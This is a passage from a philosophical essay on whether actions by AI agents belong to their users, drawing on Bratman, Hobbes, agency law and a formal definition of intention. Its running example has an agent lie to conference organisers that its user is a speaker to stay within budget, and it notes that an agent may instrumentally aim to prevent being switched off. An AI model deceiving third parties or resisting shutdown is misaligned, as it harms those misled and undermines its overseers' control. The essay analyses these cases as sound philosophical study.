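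It seems clear that the player hit target 1 intentionally. According to the Simple View, he must then have intended to hit it. His attitude to target 2 was the same, so he must have intended to hit that one as well. But he knew he could not hit both, so intending to hit both would have been irrational, even though playing both games was a sensible strategy. Bratman concludes that the player hit target 1 intentionally but did not intend to hit it. The player intended something weaker, such as to try for each target.

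A defender of the Simple View could reply that the player intentionally hit only one of the two targets, not target 1 in particular. Bratman answers with a different case that he thinks does fit that description. You shoot at a single target, knowing that it is either target 1 or target 2 but not which, because the label is on the back. You hit it, and it turns out to be target 1. You intentionally hit one of the two targets, but you did not intentionally hit target 1. The video-game player, in contrast, can see target 1, steers towards it in particular and stops when he sees that he has hit it.

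Bratman uses the term *motivational potential* for everything that a person could do intentionally in carrying out an intention, given her other wants and beliefs, which includes more than what she intends. A marathon runner who knows that the race will wear down her sneakers doesn't usually intend to wear them down. But if they are a family heirloom and she notices the damage as she runs, she may be wearing them down intentionally. A skilled basketball player who intends to shoot a jump shot doesn't need a separate intention to stop on his left foot as part of the shot, because his plans only need to be as detailed as his skill requires. He may still stop on that foot intentionally, especially if he has recently injured it and is aware of what he is doing.

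The jump shot is a useful model for delegation because the player leaves the footwork to his training. But Mara is also like the person who can't see the label on the target. She wanted a flight, and nothing she did was aimed at the 7.10 departure rather than the one at noon. So even if the booking was her act, we should say at most that she intentionally booked a flight, not that she intentionally booked the 7.10. The executor view can accept this, since an act only has to be intentional under one description.

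### From planning to delegating

Bratman's theory is about people who fill in their own plans, and he does not extend it to human delegates or AI agents. Yao (2026) applies the theory to AI agents in *Acting with AI*, but uses it to identify which factors should matter when courts allocate liability and does not derive authorship from it.

The argument for the extension begins with the fact that a person intends an end before she has chosen the means. When she later chooses a means and acts on it, she is carrying out her earlier intention. She doesn't have to deliberate to choose the means, as the basketball player's training shows. In each of these cases, the step belongs to the plan because it helps to achieve the end, it is compatible with the person's other plans, and she takes it because she has the plan. The process that produced the step doesn't seem to matter. If that is right, it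 shouldn't matter whether the process took place in the planner's head, in her secretary's head or on a server.

The last move is the weakest, because the basketball player relies on his own training, while Mara relies on a server that is not part of her. One of Bratman's conditions for saying that the video-game player hits the target intentionally is that the success depends on the player's own relevant skills. Mara's cheap flight depended on the software's skill at searching. A defender can reply that Bratman offers these conditions as sufficient and leaves room for others. The way we describe large projects also gives the executor view some support. We say that Caesar built a bridge over the Rhine, and that a couple built a house in the country, although they may never have touched a brick. But we don't say that the couple laid the bricks. When people carry out someone else's plan, we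 tend to credit the planner with the overall result and the people who carry it out with the detailed work. The executor view therefore gives us more reason to say that Mara arranged her flight than that she clicked a particular button.

While working on a plan, a delegate can also take many actions that don't fill it in. The extension needs three conditions to exclude these.

An AI agent fills a gap in the user's plan only if the step it adds is a means to the user's end. If the agent signs Mara up for an airline's newsletter while looking for flights, and this does nothing to get her to Lisbon, the sign-up doesn't fill a gap in her plan. The same is true if the newsletter is a side effect of the booking, just as wearing out your sneakers is not part of a plan to run a marathon.

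The step must also fit the user's other plans. Suppose the traveller to San Francisco had asked the hotel's concierge to arrange his ride. A concierge who knew nothing about the old friend might well have booked the afternoon limousine, which would have served the traveller's end and been good value but conflicted with what he had already planned. Someone who fills in her own plan can draw on everything else she intends, whereas an instruction contains only a little of it. Access to a calendar helps, but it won't show that Mara has resolved never again to fly with the airline that lost her luggage. The steps must also fit one another. A flight and a hotel might each be within her budget but together exceed it.

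This condition depends on what the user's plans are, not on what the delegate could reasonably believe about them. The concierge may have done nothing wrong in booking the limousine. Filling in a plan is also different from changing one. The AI agent found that the trip clashed with the dinner, so Mara could not carry out both plans, and neither plan specified which should take priority.

Finally, the user's continuing intention must guide the step. The story of the stampeding pigs showed that it isn't enough for her intention to set things going. Suppose that Mara learns the conference has been cancelled and tells the AI agent to stop, but it books the flight anyway. On the executor view, the booking does not carry out Mara's plan, because she has abandoned it, though she may still have to sort it out with the airline. In *White v Ridley*, by contrast, the airline's carriage of the cannabis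 still counted against the man who had tried to call it off.

The case is harder if she sleeps through the news. She still intends to go, since people don't lose their intentions when they fall asleep, but she would drop the intention if she knew. Bratman says people rarely deliberate about whether to reconsider a plan, and instead rely on habits of noticing when a change is important enough. An AI agent working overnight has to notice such changes for the user and decide whether to carry on, stop or wake her. If it carries on despite a change that would obviously have stopped her, her intention explains why it started but no longer guides what it does.

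Users can provide some of this guidance in advance, as Mara does by limiting the AI agent's spending to 900 euros. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) proposes a more systematic version, in which every intention of an AI system would include conditions for staying in force and for ending, and a set of permitted kinds of behaviour. These intentions would be the system's commitments, but a user who wrote the conditions herself would have more control over which steps still carried out her plan.

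### Who settles the open questions

David Velleman's *How to Share an Intention* (1997) raised a difficulty for delegation as well as for accounts of joint action on which each person intends that *we* do something together. Velleman argued that to intend something is to settle it. If our going for a walk is partly up to you, I can't settle that we will go, so it is unclear how I can intend it.

One objection to the executor view is that Mara decided only to go to Lisbon, while the AI agent chose her flight. According to this objection, a choice and the action that follows from it belong to whoever makes the choice, so the more Mara leaves to the agent, the less of what is done counts as her action.

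Roth (2004), in *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments*, holds that people who act together can act directly on one another's intentions. Roth considers this relevantly similar to the way I can act today on an intention I formed yesterday without going back over my reasons for it.

His argument starts from the commitments people take on when they act together. Suppose two people are going to Las Vegas by car and only one can drive. If the one who can drive says "we intend to go to Vegas by car, but I will not do the driving", she is incoherent, so the shared intention must commit her individually. The participants are also committed to each other. If Jack and Sue are walking together and Jack walks too fast, Sue is entitled to complain in a way that a passer-by is not, and her complaint is part of their walking together.

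If Roth is right, a human assistant who books Mara's flight could be acting directly on Mara's intention, without needing a separate intention for the trip. It is less clear that this helps with software, because Roth explains how one person can act on another's intention by appeal to the authority and entitlement they have in relation to each other. Mara can complain to her AI agent, and it may apologise and change the booking, but that doesn't show that the agent owed her anything.

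A better reply is that people can settle a question by choosing how it will be settled. Someone who orders the dish of the day without asking what it is has still ordered the fish that the cook chose. Two friends who toss a coin to decide between films have themselves chosen the film. Similarly, Mara settled that she would take whichever suitable flight the software found. Bratman's own answer to Velleman was that I can intend something that depends on your decision if I can reliably predict that you will decide accordingly.

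This reply works only as far as the user can predict the range of results. The diner knows the kitchen will serve something edible, and Mara knows a search for flights will end in a flight. If the software chooses among steps that would never have occurred to Mara, she has decided much less by leaving the choice to it.

### Finding out from the inbox

Anscombe's account of intentional action raises another objection. She held that people who act intentionally know what they are doing without having to observe it. The man at the pump can say that he is pumping water without watching his arm. If he learns only by observation that his pumping is also making a clicking noise, he isn't making the noise intentionally. Mara learns about her flight by reading her email in the morning, which is also how she would learn what a colleague had done overnight. By Anscombe's standard, she seems not to have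 booked it intentionally.

In *Intention*, Anscombe imagines a case closer to delegation, in which a man directs the construction of a building purely by giving orders, without seeing it or getting any reports. She credits him with practical knowledge of what is being done, so a person can have this knowledge even when other people do the work far away. But the director has an almost superhuman grasp of the project and knows what is being built because he ordered it. Mara ordered only a result, so if all goes well, she can know in his way that she is getting herself to Lisbon, but not that she has a seat on the 7.10.

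Someone can act intentionally without knowing that she will succeed. Davidson's man with the carbon copies did not know whether he was making ten, and Bratman agrees that he could have been making them intentionally. The video-game player doubted that he would hit his target. But both were aware of what they were trying to do at the time, one by pressing hard and the other by steering, so these cases don't show that someone can act intentionally while asleep and unaware that anything is happening.

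The executor view is stronger if it relies on the fact that some actions last a long time and have gaps in them. A man building a shed over several weekends can truthfully say on a Wednesday night that he is building a shed, and this remains true after he falls asleep. Likewise, Mara's action of getting to Lisbon began before she went to bed and will end when she arrives. On this account, the booking is one stage in an action that she knows about under a broad description, even if she knows nothing about the booking itself.

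A sceptic will object that no work gets done on the shed while its owner sleeps, whereas the most important part of Mara's action happened overnight. If a neighbour put up the roof at night as a surprise, that would not be the owner's work. If the owner had asked him to do it, we might say that the owner was having the roof put on. "Having it done" may also be the most accurate description of what Mara did, since it treats the booking as part of her project without implying that she carried out each step.

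Mara's position would change if the AI agent had reported each step and she had read the reports. She would then be more like the runner who notices her sneakers wearing down, and it would be much harder for her to say that something was going on without her.

### An executor with no plans

So far, the AI agent has been described as working out the means to an end. An opponent of the executor view can object that this creates a dilemma. If the AI agent has no plans, it has not planned anything for Mara, and its output is just something that happened after she typed. If it does have plans, it acts on those, and its steps are its own actions rather than Mara's.

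Computer scientists have long used Bratman's theory to design software. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) sketches a program whose existing plans would limit how much further reasoning it had to do. Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment* formally analyses the three roles of intention, partly by specifying when an artificial agent may drop a goal. Current AI agents work differently, but their behaviour often fits the three roles. An agent booking a trip, for example, behaves like a planner when it lists the smaller goals involved, discards flights over budget and checks that the booking has gone through.

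Whether an AI agent has plans depends on what a plan is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts two views about when to attribute mental states to something. On Dennett's view, it is appropriate when doing so helps predict its behaviour. The more common view requires it to have the right internal representations. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention in a way that could apply to AI systems and covers the means they adopt as well as their ends.

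The executor view can hold whether or not the software has plans of its own. If it has none, it can still fill in the details of Mara's plan. The basketball player's trained reflexes fill in the details of his shot without having plans, and a navigation system can do the same for a driver's route to Porto. A critic may object that the driver acts on each suggestion by turning the wheel, while Mara acted on none of the AI agent's choices. This difference makes the third condition harder to meet, since only her standing intention and her instruction could guide the steps.

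If the software has plans of its own, the user's plan can still explain what it does. A couple are still having a house built when their builder has detailed plans for the scaffolding, because both plans can explain the same piece of work. But the more detailed descriptions of the work are not true of the couple, just as Davidson's Jones may have killed Clifford but did not shoot him. So if AI agents have plans, Mara arranged her flight in the way that the couple built their house. If they don't, the executor view comes close to the tool view, except that it provides a test for which of the tool's outputs carry out the user's plan. The tool view treats the flight and the false message to the organisers alike, as things Mara did with her software.

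### Whether the user and the AI agent act together

People who work with AI agents for hours often say that "we" fixed the program or planned the holiday. In *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992), Bratman described what distinguishes two people who paint a house together from two who merely happen to be painting the same house. In his account, the participants respond to each other's intentions and actions, and both are committed to the joint activity and to supporting each other's efforts. Two people who sing a duet, with neither prepared to help if the other stumbles, are singing together intentionally but not cooperating in Bratman's sense.

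Yao presents the account as five conditions. Each participant must intend that they do the activity together. Their plans must interlock, so that each intends to reach the goal through the other's contribution. They must adjust to each other as they go, and each must persist as long as the other does. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

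According to Yao, current AI systems can imitate three of these. They adjust their output to the user's feedback, break her goal down into steps that depend on what she provides, and keep the context of a task over many exchanges. But Yao denies that these systems intend to act jointly with anyone, have normative commitments or share common knowledge. The result is a "functional illusion" of cooperation, which leads users to trust the software and check it less.

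The imitation is better in some settings than in others. A programmer who reads and corrects each change is responding to the AI agent as well as getting responses from it. While Mara sleeps, only the agent can adjust. Interlocking plans also require more than a list of steps. In Bratman's account, the participants' detailed plans have to mesh, which means that some way of carrying out the activity must fit both. If I intend that we paint the house red all over and you intend that we paint it blue all over, our plans don't mesh, and neither of us may get our way by trickery. An AI agent can check its steps against the plans the user has told it about, but it can't check them against plans she hasn't mentioned unless it asks or has some other way to find out.

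Persistence is the easiest condition to imitate and to misread. An AI agent may retry a failed payment forty times without being committed to the trip as a travelling companion would be. Mara would have grounds to feel let down by a companion who dropped out without a word, whereas a software crash would give her grounds to be annoyed and perhaps to ask the developer for her money back.

So an AI agent can match the outward coordination of shared activity, at least while the user is taking part, but there is little reason to think it meets the conditions of joint intention, commitment and common knowledge. This doesn't refute the executor view, which doesn't require the user and the AI agent to act together. If they did, the booking would be something *they* had done, and part of it would be the software's own action. Many human arrangements also lack shared activity. The lawyer's signature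 on the settlement bound Anghel because the lawyer had authority to sign for her. The two need not have been engaged in any joint activity at the time, and Anghel may have had no plan that the signature filled in.

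## The AI agent as authorised representative

Anghel's lawyer could settle her insurance claim, whether or not the settlement fitted any plan of hers, because she had authorised him to act for her. On the representative view, an AI agent's act is likewise the user's if she authorised it, whatever she had in mind when it happened. For the 7.10 flight to be Mara's purchase, she must have given the software authority to book flights and the booking must fall within that authority, but she needn't have planned it or been awake.

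Unlike the tool view, the representative view lets the user disown some of what the software does, because the software's authority has limits. The view depends on the claim that people can make an act their own by authorising it, which philosophers have defended since the seventeenth century. It also requires that software can receive authority, which many lawyers deny.

### Hobbes on authors and actors

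In "Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated", chapter 16 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes (1651) takes his vocabulary from the theatre. The Latin word *persona* meant a mask worn on stage, and Hobbes calls anyone who speaks or acts for someone else an actor. The person who owns the actor's words and deeds is the author. Hobbes compares this to owning goods. An owner has a right to his possessions, and an author has a right to do certain things. An actor has authority when the author has licensed him to do those things.

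If an actor makes an agreement by authority, it binds the author as if he had made it himself, but only "so far-forth as is in their Commission". An author who sets no limits owns everything his actor does in his name. Anyone who deals with an actor without checking his authority does so at his own risk, because an agreement can't bind someone who is not its author. If the actor only pretended to have authority, the agreement binds the actor alone.

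Hobbes also thinks that people can represent things, as a rector can act for a church or an overseer for a bridge. The bridge can't authorise its overseer, so whoever owns or governs it must do so, and the arrangement works only where there is a state. In these examples a person acts for a thing, so they aren't a precedent for Mara's case, in which software acts for a person. Hobbes's rule about pretended authority also suggests a difficulty, because an actor who goes beyond his commission is bound by the agreement himself, and software can't keep an agreement or compensate anyone for breaking one.

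### How a spokesperson's words become the company's

Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, uses the example of a spokesperson to explain how one person's words can come to be another's, which Hobbes doesn't explain. Suppose she reads out a statement that her company is closing a factory. Only she speaks, but the company has announced the closure. If a passer-by had read out the same words, the company would have announced nothing.

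Ludwig's explanation begins with rules that create the activities they govern. There would be no chess without the rules of chess, and a piece of wood is a king only because the players treat it as one. Chess kings and banknotes have what he calls status functions, which they can serve only because the people involved accept that they do. Ludwig calls a status function a status role when it belongs to someone who accepts it and has to use her own agency to fulfil it, as a judge does.

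Being a spokesperson is a status role. A company gives someone the role and a message, and the public accepts that what she says in that role commits the company. So the company needs an arrangement with its audience as well as with her. Her announcement fails if the audience can't recognise that she is speaking as the company's spokesperson.

The same mechanism works for individuals. If I give someone a power of attorney, a document that authorises him to act for me, I can sell my house even though he signs the papers. Ludwig imagines giving someone a power of attorney to invest his money as she thinks best. He then buys and sells stocks through her, but he does not intentionally buy the particular stocks that she chooses. This is similar to the result on the executor view, where Mara intentionally booked a flight but not the 7.10 in particular. On Ludwig's account, she could have intentionally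 booked a flight even without a plan that the 7.10 filled in.

People can buy, sell and announce things through a representative because rules define what counts as doing so, and under those rules one person's signature can count as another person's sale. Some actions can't be done this way. As Ludwig points out, you can't butter your bread by having someone else butter it. But people can make statements through others, so the message to the conference organisers could in principle be Mara's statement. It would be her lie only if she also knew it was false.

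Unlike the spokesperson, Mara's AI agent writes from her own email account. The friends who received the cancellation presumably thought she had typed it, so they didn't recognise anyone as her representative. A defender of the view could say that people accept messages from Mara's account as hers, however she produces them. That may be true, but it would give the accepted status to the account and leave the AI agent without a recognised role.

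### Why ordering a killing is not acting by proxy

Building on Ludwig's account, Garcia-Godinez (2026) holds in *Proxy Responsibility* that an action by proxy consists of two events, the principal's authorisation and the proxy's execution, and that each party performs one of them intentionally. By authorising the proxy, the principal transfers a *normative capacity*, which is the standing to do something under a set of legal, moral or social rules. People can't transfer a capacity they don't have, so I can't authorise an estate agent to sell a house I don't own.

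Suppose Brian kills Scott because I ordered him to. Garcia-Godinez calls it loose language to say that I killed Scott by proxy, because I have no right to kill Scott that I could pass on to Brian. A mafia boss may "authorise" a killing under the rules of the mafia, but this has no force outside them. Garcia-Godinez compares it to one player authorising another to buy a country in a board game, since nobody owns the country when the game is over.

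I would still be to blame for giving the order, since people can be complicit in a murder without committing it by proxy. Hobbes, by contrast, thinks that if an actor has already bound himself to obey and breaks the law of nature on the author's orders, the author, not the actor, has broken it.

If Garcia-Godinez is right, a user can make her AI agent's honest purchase her own act by authorising it, but she can't do the same with a fraud she tells it to commit. It would be absurd if she escaped responsibility for the fraud for that reason. She can still be liable under the law of innocent agency, like the mother who sent the laudanum, but that liability depends on what she intended and caused, not on any authority she gave. So authorisation can't be the only way for an AI agent's act to be the user's.

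Wrongdoing does not always rule out acting by proxy, however. Garcia-Godinez gives the example of an owner who sells a defective house through an estate agent when both know about the defect. The owner has the standing to sell his house, so he can sell it through someone else, even dishonestly. Killing requires no such standing, so a person who orders a killing has none to transfer.

In the house sale, Garcia-Godinez would blame both parties, because each intentionally contributed. Either could have an excuse, such as not knowing about the defect through no fault of his own. He thinks the duty to compensate depends instead on who the author of the action is. If a company's spokesperson stays within her authority, the company is the author of the announcement and must compensate outsiders for any damage it causes. If she disregards her instructions, she becomes the author and must compensate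 the company, though the company may also be liable for supervising her badly.

This division depends on the proxy being able to bear responsibility. Garcia-Godinez's proxies accept certain risks when they take on the role, but an AI agent doesn't accept any risks and has no money. If Mara's AI agent goes beyond its authority, his rule treats the act as the agent's own, even though the agent can't compensate anyone for it. In his one example involving AI, a contractor installs a system that doesn't comply with data protection rules, and the contractor, not the system, is the proxy that has to pay.

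### What the law counts as authority

In American law, the standard statement of the rules is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), which courts often follow although it isn't legislation. Section 2.02, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency Law* (2025), defines the scope of a representative's actual authority. It covers whatever the principal's words and conduct designate or imply, together with acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives". Its scope depends on how the representative reasonably understands her wishes and objectives when he decides how to act. If he knows what she means by her words, that meaning counts. Otherwise, he must interpret them as a reasonable person in his position would, given the context and his duty to her.

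Under the "necessary or incidental" clause, authority can cover steps the principal never thought of. In Open Casebook's example, someone who has agreed to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's account, even if nobody mentioned petrol. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes an assistant whose boss hands him a document at three in the afternoon that has to reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The boss says it is urgent and picks up the phone before the assistant can ask questions. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, though UPS would have cost $100 and the post office $75. Desai and Riedl conclude that the assistant probably had authority to choose the expensive carrier, given the urgency and the lack of directions, even though the boss may not have thought about carriers at all.

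Authority can therefore cover steps that don't fit the principal's plans. The concierge booked the limousine for an afternoon when the traveller was meeting an old friend, but had no way of knowing this. If the booking was a reasonable response to the request, the concierge had authority to make it, and the traveller has to pay.

An action can serve the principal's objective and still fall outside the agent's authority. Open Casebook gives the example of an assistant who receives five dollars to fetch a cup of coffee and buys a $12,000 espresso machine on the boss's account. The machine would provide coffee, but the assistant could hardly have thought the boss wanted it.

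In *Koricic v. Beverly Enterprises-Nebraska* (2009), the Nebraska Supreme Court decided which documents a son had authority to sign for his mother. Frank Koricic had for years signed medical documents for his elderly mother, Manda, who had limited English. When she moved into a nursing home, they agreed that he would handle the paperwork, which included an agreement to settle disputes by arbitration instead of in court. The judges held that Frank had authority to sign the documents required for admission, but not the arbitration agreement, because it was optional.

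By the same reasoning, if an airline sells tickets only to people who accept its terms, a human assistant with authority to book Mara's flight would have authority to accept those terms, but not to enrol her in an optional membership scheme. His authority to cancel her dinner is less clear. She can reach Lisbon without cancelling, but an assistant who had kept her diary for years might reasonably see the cancellation as incidental to the trip, while a new assistant ought to ask. Neither could reasonably take a budget of 900 euros as permission to pose as a speaker. But conduct can also confer authority. If Mara had noticed similar bluffs on earlier trips and used the assistant again without objecting, he would have more reason to think that she approved.

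Authority can end without the principal saying anything. Under section 3.09 of the Restatement, it ends when circumstances should lead the representative to conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the act. An assistant who saw that the conference had been cancelled would lose his authority to book the flight, even if Mara was asleep. If Mara withdrew his instructions herself, the change would take effect under section 3.10 only once he had notice of it. A booking he made before then would still bind her, even though she no longer intended it.

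Garcia-Godinez is more generous to principals on this point. He imagines a company that withdraws its spokesperson's authority to disclose prices, but she discloses them before learning of the change. In his view, the company may be able to deny liability because she exceeded her amended authority. The Restatement's rule seems fairer, because the principal is the one who can make sure the agent learns of the change.

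### Apparent authority and ratification

A principal can also be bound by an act she did not authorise. Under section 2.03, a representative has apparent authority when an outsider reasonably believes the representative is authorised and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did, not just to the representative's own assurances.

DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* illustrates this with two cases. In one, *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), a record company hired singers for recitals where audiences could compare their live voices with recordings. The company had authorised its representative to offer only fees that depended on each recital's revenue, but he promised the singers unconditional payment. Unconditional payment was normal in the music business, and the singers didn't know about the restriction, so his promise bound the company.

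In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), a man used an email address at Recovery Express's domain to arrange to buy old railway cars. His cheque for about $115,000 bounced, and the seller sued Recovery Express. The judge found that by giving the man the address, the company had indicated that he was associated with it, but not that he could buy railway cars on its behalf. The judge reasoned that otherwise a night watchman with a company email address could sign the same contracts as the president.

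Suppose Mara tells a hotel that her assistant will arrange her stay, and privately tells him to spend no more than 100 euros a night. If he agrees to 150, she probably owes the hotel 150. Hobbes would have said that the hotel took the risk, since Mara was not the author of that agreement. Under the modern rule of apparent authority, the agreement binds Mara even though she didn't authorise it, so the rule doesn't show that Hobbes was wrong about who the author was.

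Principals can also become bound by an unauthorised act if they approve it afterwards, which is called ratification. Under the Restatement's fourth chapter, someone can ratify an act that another person did, or claimed to do, as her representative. The act then has the legal effect it would have had with actual authority from the start. She can ratify it by saying so or by acting in a way that reasonably implies consent, such as knowingly keeping the benefits. But a ratification does not bind her if she didn't know the material facts, and she can't ratify only the parts of a transaction that suit her. Hobbes similarly held that a guardian can act for people who have lost their reason, but that they authorise what he did only if they recover and judge it reasonable.

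If a human assistant had registered Mara at the speakers' rate, she would not ratify the registration by attending the conference without knowing what he had said. She probably would ratify it if she learned the truth at breakfast and kept the discount. Even then, ratification would change the legal effect of what happened overnight, not who did it. If she didn't tell the organisers at two in the morning that she was a speaker, keeping the discount at eight can't make it true that she did. Keeping a discount she knows she isn't entitled to is a separate act of her own.

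### Whether software can hold authority

These rules assume that the representative is a person who can have rights and obligations, which excludes software. The Restatement treats a program as its user's instrument, and DeMott compares it to a typewriter or a fax machine. American statutes on electronic contracts take the same approach.

If software is only an instrument, users lose the protection that limits on authority would give them. An employer may avoid liability for harm that an employee does on an errand of his own, but DeMott denies that a malfunctioning program is like such an employee. Agency law treats the program like any other faulty machine, even if neither its user nor its designer anticipated the malfunction. Mara couldn't disown the purchase of an espresso machine by arguing that she had authorised only coffee, though she might have other defences, such as mistake.

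Another obstacle is that section 1.01 of the Restatement requires the principal to agree that the representative will act for her and under her control, and the representative to agree to do so. Desai and Riedl argue that software can't have a consensual relationship with anyone, and that agency law relies on representatives wanting to avoid lawsuits and lost pay, a motive software lacks. Kolt (2026) similarly doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on AI agents that make decisions nobody can interpret, at unprecedented speed and scale. Garcia-Godinez also requires the proxy to accept its role. In his view, a dog can't be a proxy either, because its owner can't authorise it to act for him, though he may have to pay for the damage it does.

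A defender of the representative view can reply that authority does not need the representative's assent. Leow (2019), in *Understanding Agency*, defines agency as a relationship in which one party has the power to exercise at least one of the other's own powers. She calls this a "proxy power" and holds that the principal's unilateral expression of will can justify it. If, while you are on holiday, I sign a document giving you the power to sell my car, you can come home, find the document and sell the car without first agreeing to anything. Your agreement would help explain why you owed me loyalty and care, but my decision is enough to explain why the sale binds me.

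The law also doesn't require a representative to be able to take on the obligations he creates for someone else. DeMott notes that a child with a minimum of ability can make a contract that binds an adult principal, even if the child couldn't make a binding contract for himself.

This reply removes the need for assent, but someone or something still has to exercise the power. Suppose I tell a dealer that I will buy whichever of two paintings a coin toss selects. I exercise my power to buy by agreeing in advance to accept the result, and the coin exercises no power. A royal seal, one of Ludwig's examples of a thing with a status function, is similar. Its mark on a document can count as the monarch's approval without the seal's consent, but the seal doesn't choose which documents to approve. An AI agent does choose, in the sense that it selects one flight from hundreds by comparing them with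 what Mara asked for. The agent can be her representative if this selection amounts to exercising a power. Otherwise, Mara exercises the power herself by using the agent, as I do with the coin.

A version of the representative view can hold even if the AI agent is like the coin. When Mara gives her instruction, she can be taken to declare in advance that certain results will count as her acts, and the airline can accept them on that basis. Her declaration then makes her the author, and no representative is needed. This version still differs from the tool view because she can limit her declaration, so that a bid of 640 euros for a flight could count as her act while an order for an espresso machine would not.

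Section 2.02 refers to what the representative actually understands, so courts would have to change the test slightly to apply it to software. They could ask what a reasonable person with the same instructions and information would have understood. An article in Communications of the ACM argues that treating programs as legal agents would protect the people who use and deal with them, and would not mainly be a way to grant programs rights. But a limit on authority that protects Mara can harm the airline, which may be able to recover its loss from a human assistant who exceeds his authority but can recover nothing from software. Apparent authority would help the airline only if Mara had given it reason to think the purchase was authorised.

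### Exercising the user's own entitlement

Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, use the idea of delegation to argue that websites should generally admit AI agents. They think a user who is entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an AI agent that she has authorised. The agent needs no entitlement of its own, because it is her means of exercising hers. They compare the agent to a surrogate who makes medical decisions for a patient, where blocking the surrogate would block the patient's own authority.

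In *Acting on Behalf of Another*, Edlich and Vandieken give a similar account of human representatives, whose standing to act derives from the claims, duties and powers of the person they represent. But they also hold that a representative takes that person's place. For example, someone who has given her vote to a proxy can't also cast it herself. Mara, by contrast, can still book her own flight while her AI agent is searching, so she has shared the use of her power without giving it up.

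Pattison and colleagues consider the objection that a website may stop customers from lending their accounts to friends, so it should be free to exclude AI agents too. They reply that a friend gets something he would otherwise have had to pay for, while an AI agent gets no private benefit and would never have become a customer. They accept that the AI agent must stay within the user's authorisation and the limits that apply to her. If it collected training data for its developer during the visit, it would exceed its authority. They also want AI agents to identify themselves, and would let websites impose proportionate restrictions against concrete risks such as fraud or excessive server load.

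Their paper appeared in July 2026, a few weeks before the appeals judges ruled for Perplexity on the ground that its Assistant was a tool. Pattison and colleagues also call the AI agent "effectively the tool" at one point, and compare it to a browser. The browser comparison explains why a shop shouldn't care which AI agent its customer uses. But a browser can't exceed its authority, so they need the comparison with a representative to explain why collecting data for the developer would not be part of the customer's visit.

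The medical comparison is weaker than it looks. Ludwig argues that a court-appointed guardian who manages a child's property acts in the child's name but is not her proxy. We don't say the child buys and sells, because she never authorised anyone to do so for her. The same seems true of a surrogate whom the law assigns to an unconscious patient. Mara's case is closer to that of a patient who chose her surrogate while she was well.

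Some entitlements can't be exercised through anyone else. A person can't send someone else to take their driving test, and section 3.04 of the Restatement provides that when an act can't be delegated, a representative's performance of it doesn't count as the principal's. A website might likewise offer its service only to customers who use the site themselves. Pattison and colleagues argue that websites usually shouldn't be allowed to do this, partly because AI agents save time and could give consumers power against large platforms. These are reasons to change what customers are entitled to, but they don't show that customers already have an entitlement that an AI agent can exercise for them.

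Even where delegation is allowed, the AI agent can exercise only the user's own entitlements. Mara was entitled to register for the conference as an ordinary participant, and could have done so herself or through her AI agent. She was never entitled to the speakers' discount, so her agent was not entitled to claim it on her behalf.

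## The AI agent as a separate actor, and the responsibility gap

The AI agent falsely told the conference organisers that Mara was a speaker. This was not part of her plan, and she could not have authorised it. According to the fourth view, her instruction explains why the agent started work, but misleading the organisers was the agent's act, not hers.

The first argument for this view is based on how AI agents behave. An AI agent chooses methods that nobody specified, tries another when one fails, and often keeps going until it reaches the goal. We would take this behaviour in a person or an animal as a sign of acting for a purpose.

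Functionalism, a common theory in the philosophy of mind, allows us to say the same of software. It holds that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role in a system, whether the system is made of neurons or computer chips. Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, uses a test for actors by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. An actor has states that represent how things are and states that specify how things should be, and it can use them to intervene when they don't match. Köhler thinks AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, probably passes this test, because it keeps track of the board, aims to win and picks its moves accordingly. Mara's AI agent would pass too, since it keeps track of prices and aims to find a trip for under 900 euros. But Köhler admits that the test is easy to pass, and it doesn't distinguish the results a system aims at from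 those it merely causes.

### A definition of what a system intends

Ward and colleagues define this difference in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intends to collect the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car. In general, a system intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome from some other action would make that action just as good for the system.

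To write this in symbols, let *π* be the policy the system follows, meaning its rule for choosing actions, and let *π′* be another policy it could have followed. *U* is the system's utility, a number for how good a result is by the system's own standard, and E is the expected value, an average weighted by probability. *Y* is a set of outcomes, and *W* is the set of circumstances in which we hold those outcomes fixed. In slightly simplified notation, the system intends the outcomes in *Y* if

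E[*U* under *π*] ≤ E[*U* under *π′*, with *Y* held in *W* at its values under *π*]

and no smaller *Y* or *W* would satisfy the inequality. The second condition keeps out side effects. The inequality still holds if we add the destruction of the car to Bob's insurance money, but the money is enough without it.

Suppose Mara's flight costs 640 euros and the conference fee is 300, or 150 for speakers. The trip then costs 940 euros if the software registers her honestly and 790 if it falsely registers her as a speaker. Suppose also that a trip within the limit is worth 10 to the software, a trip over the limit is worth 0, and the software expects the organisers to believe the lie nine times out of ten. Lying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 = 9, while honesty has 0. Now suppose the organisers would believe Mara is a speaker in the same nine cases out of ten even if the software didn't lie.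 Honesty would then also be worth 9. Because lying would be no better than honesty (9 ≤ 9), the software intends the organisers to believe falsely that Mara is a speaker.

Suppose the organisers also print her a speaker's badge. If we hold only the badge fixed, honesty is still worth 0, which is less than 9, so the badge is a side effect.

By the same test, a robot that has to fetch coffee intends to get the beans, and if people might switch it off before it finishes, it also intends to prevent that. Researchers call these instrumental goals.

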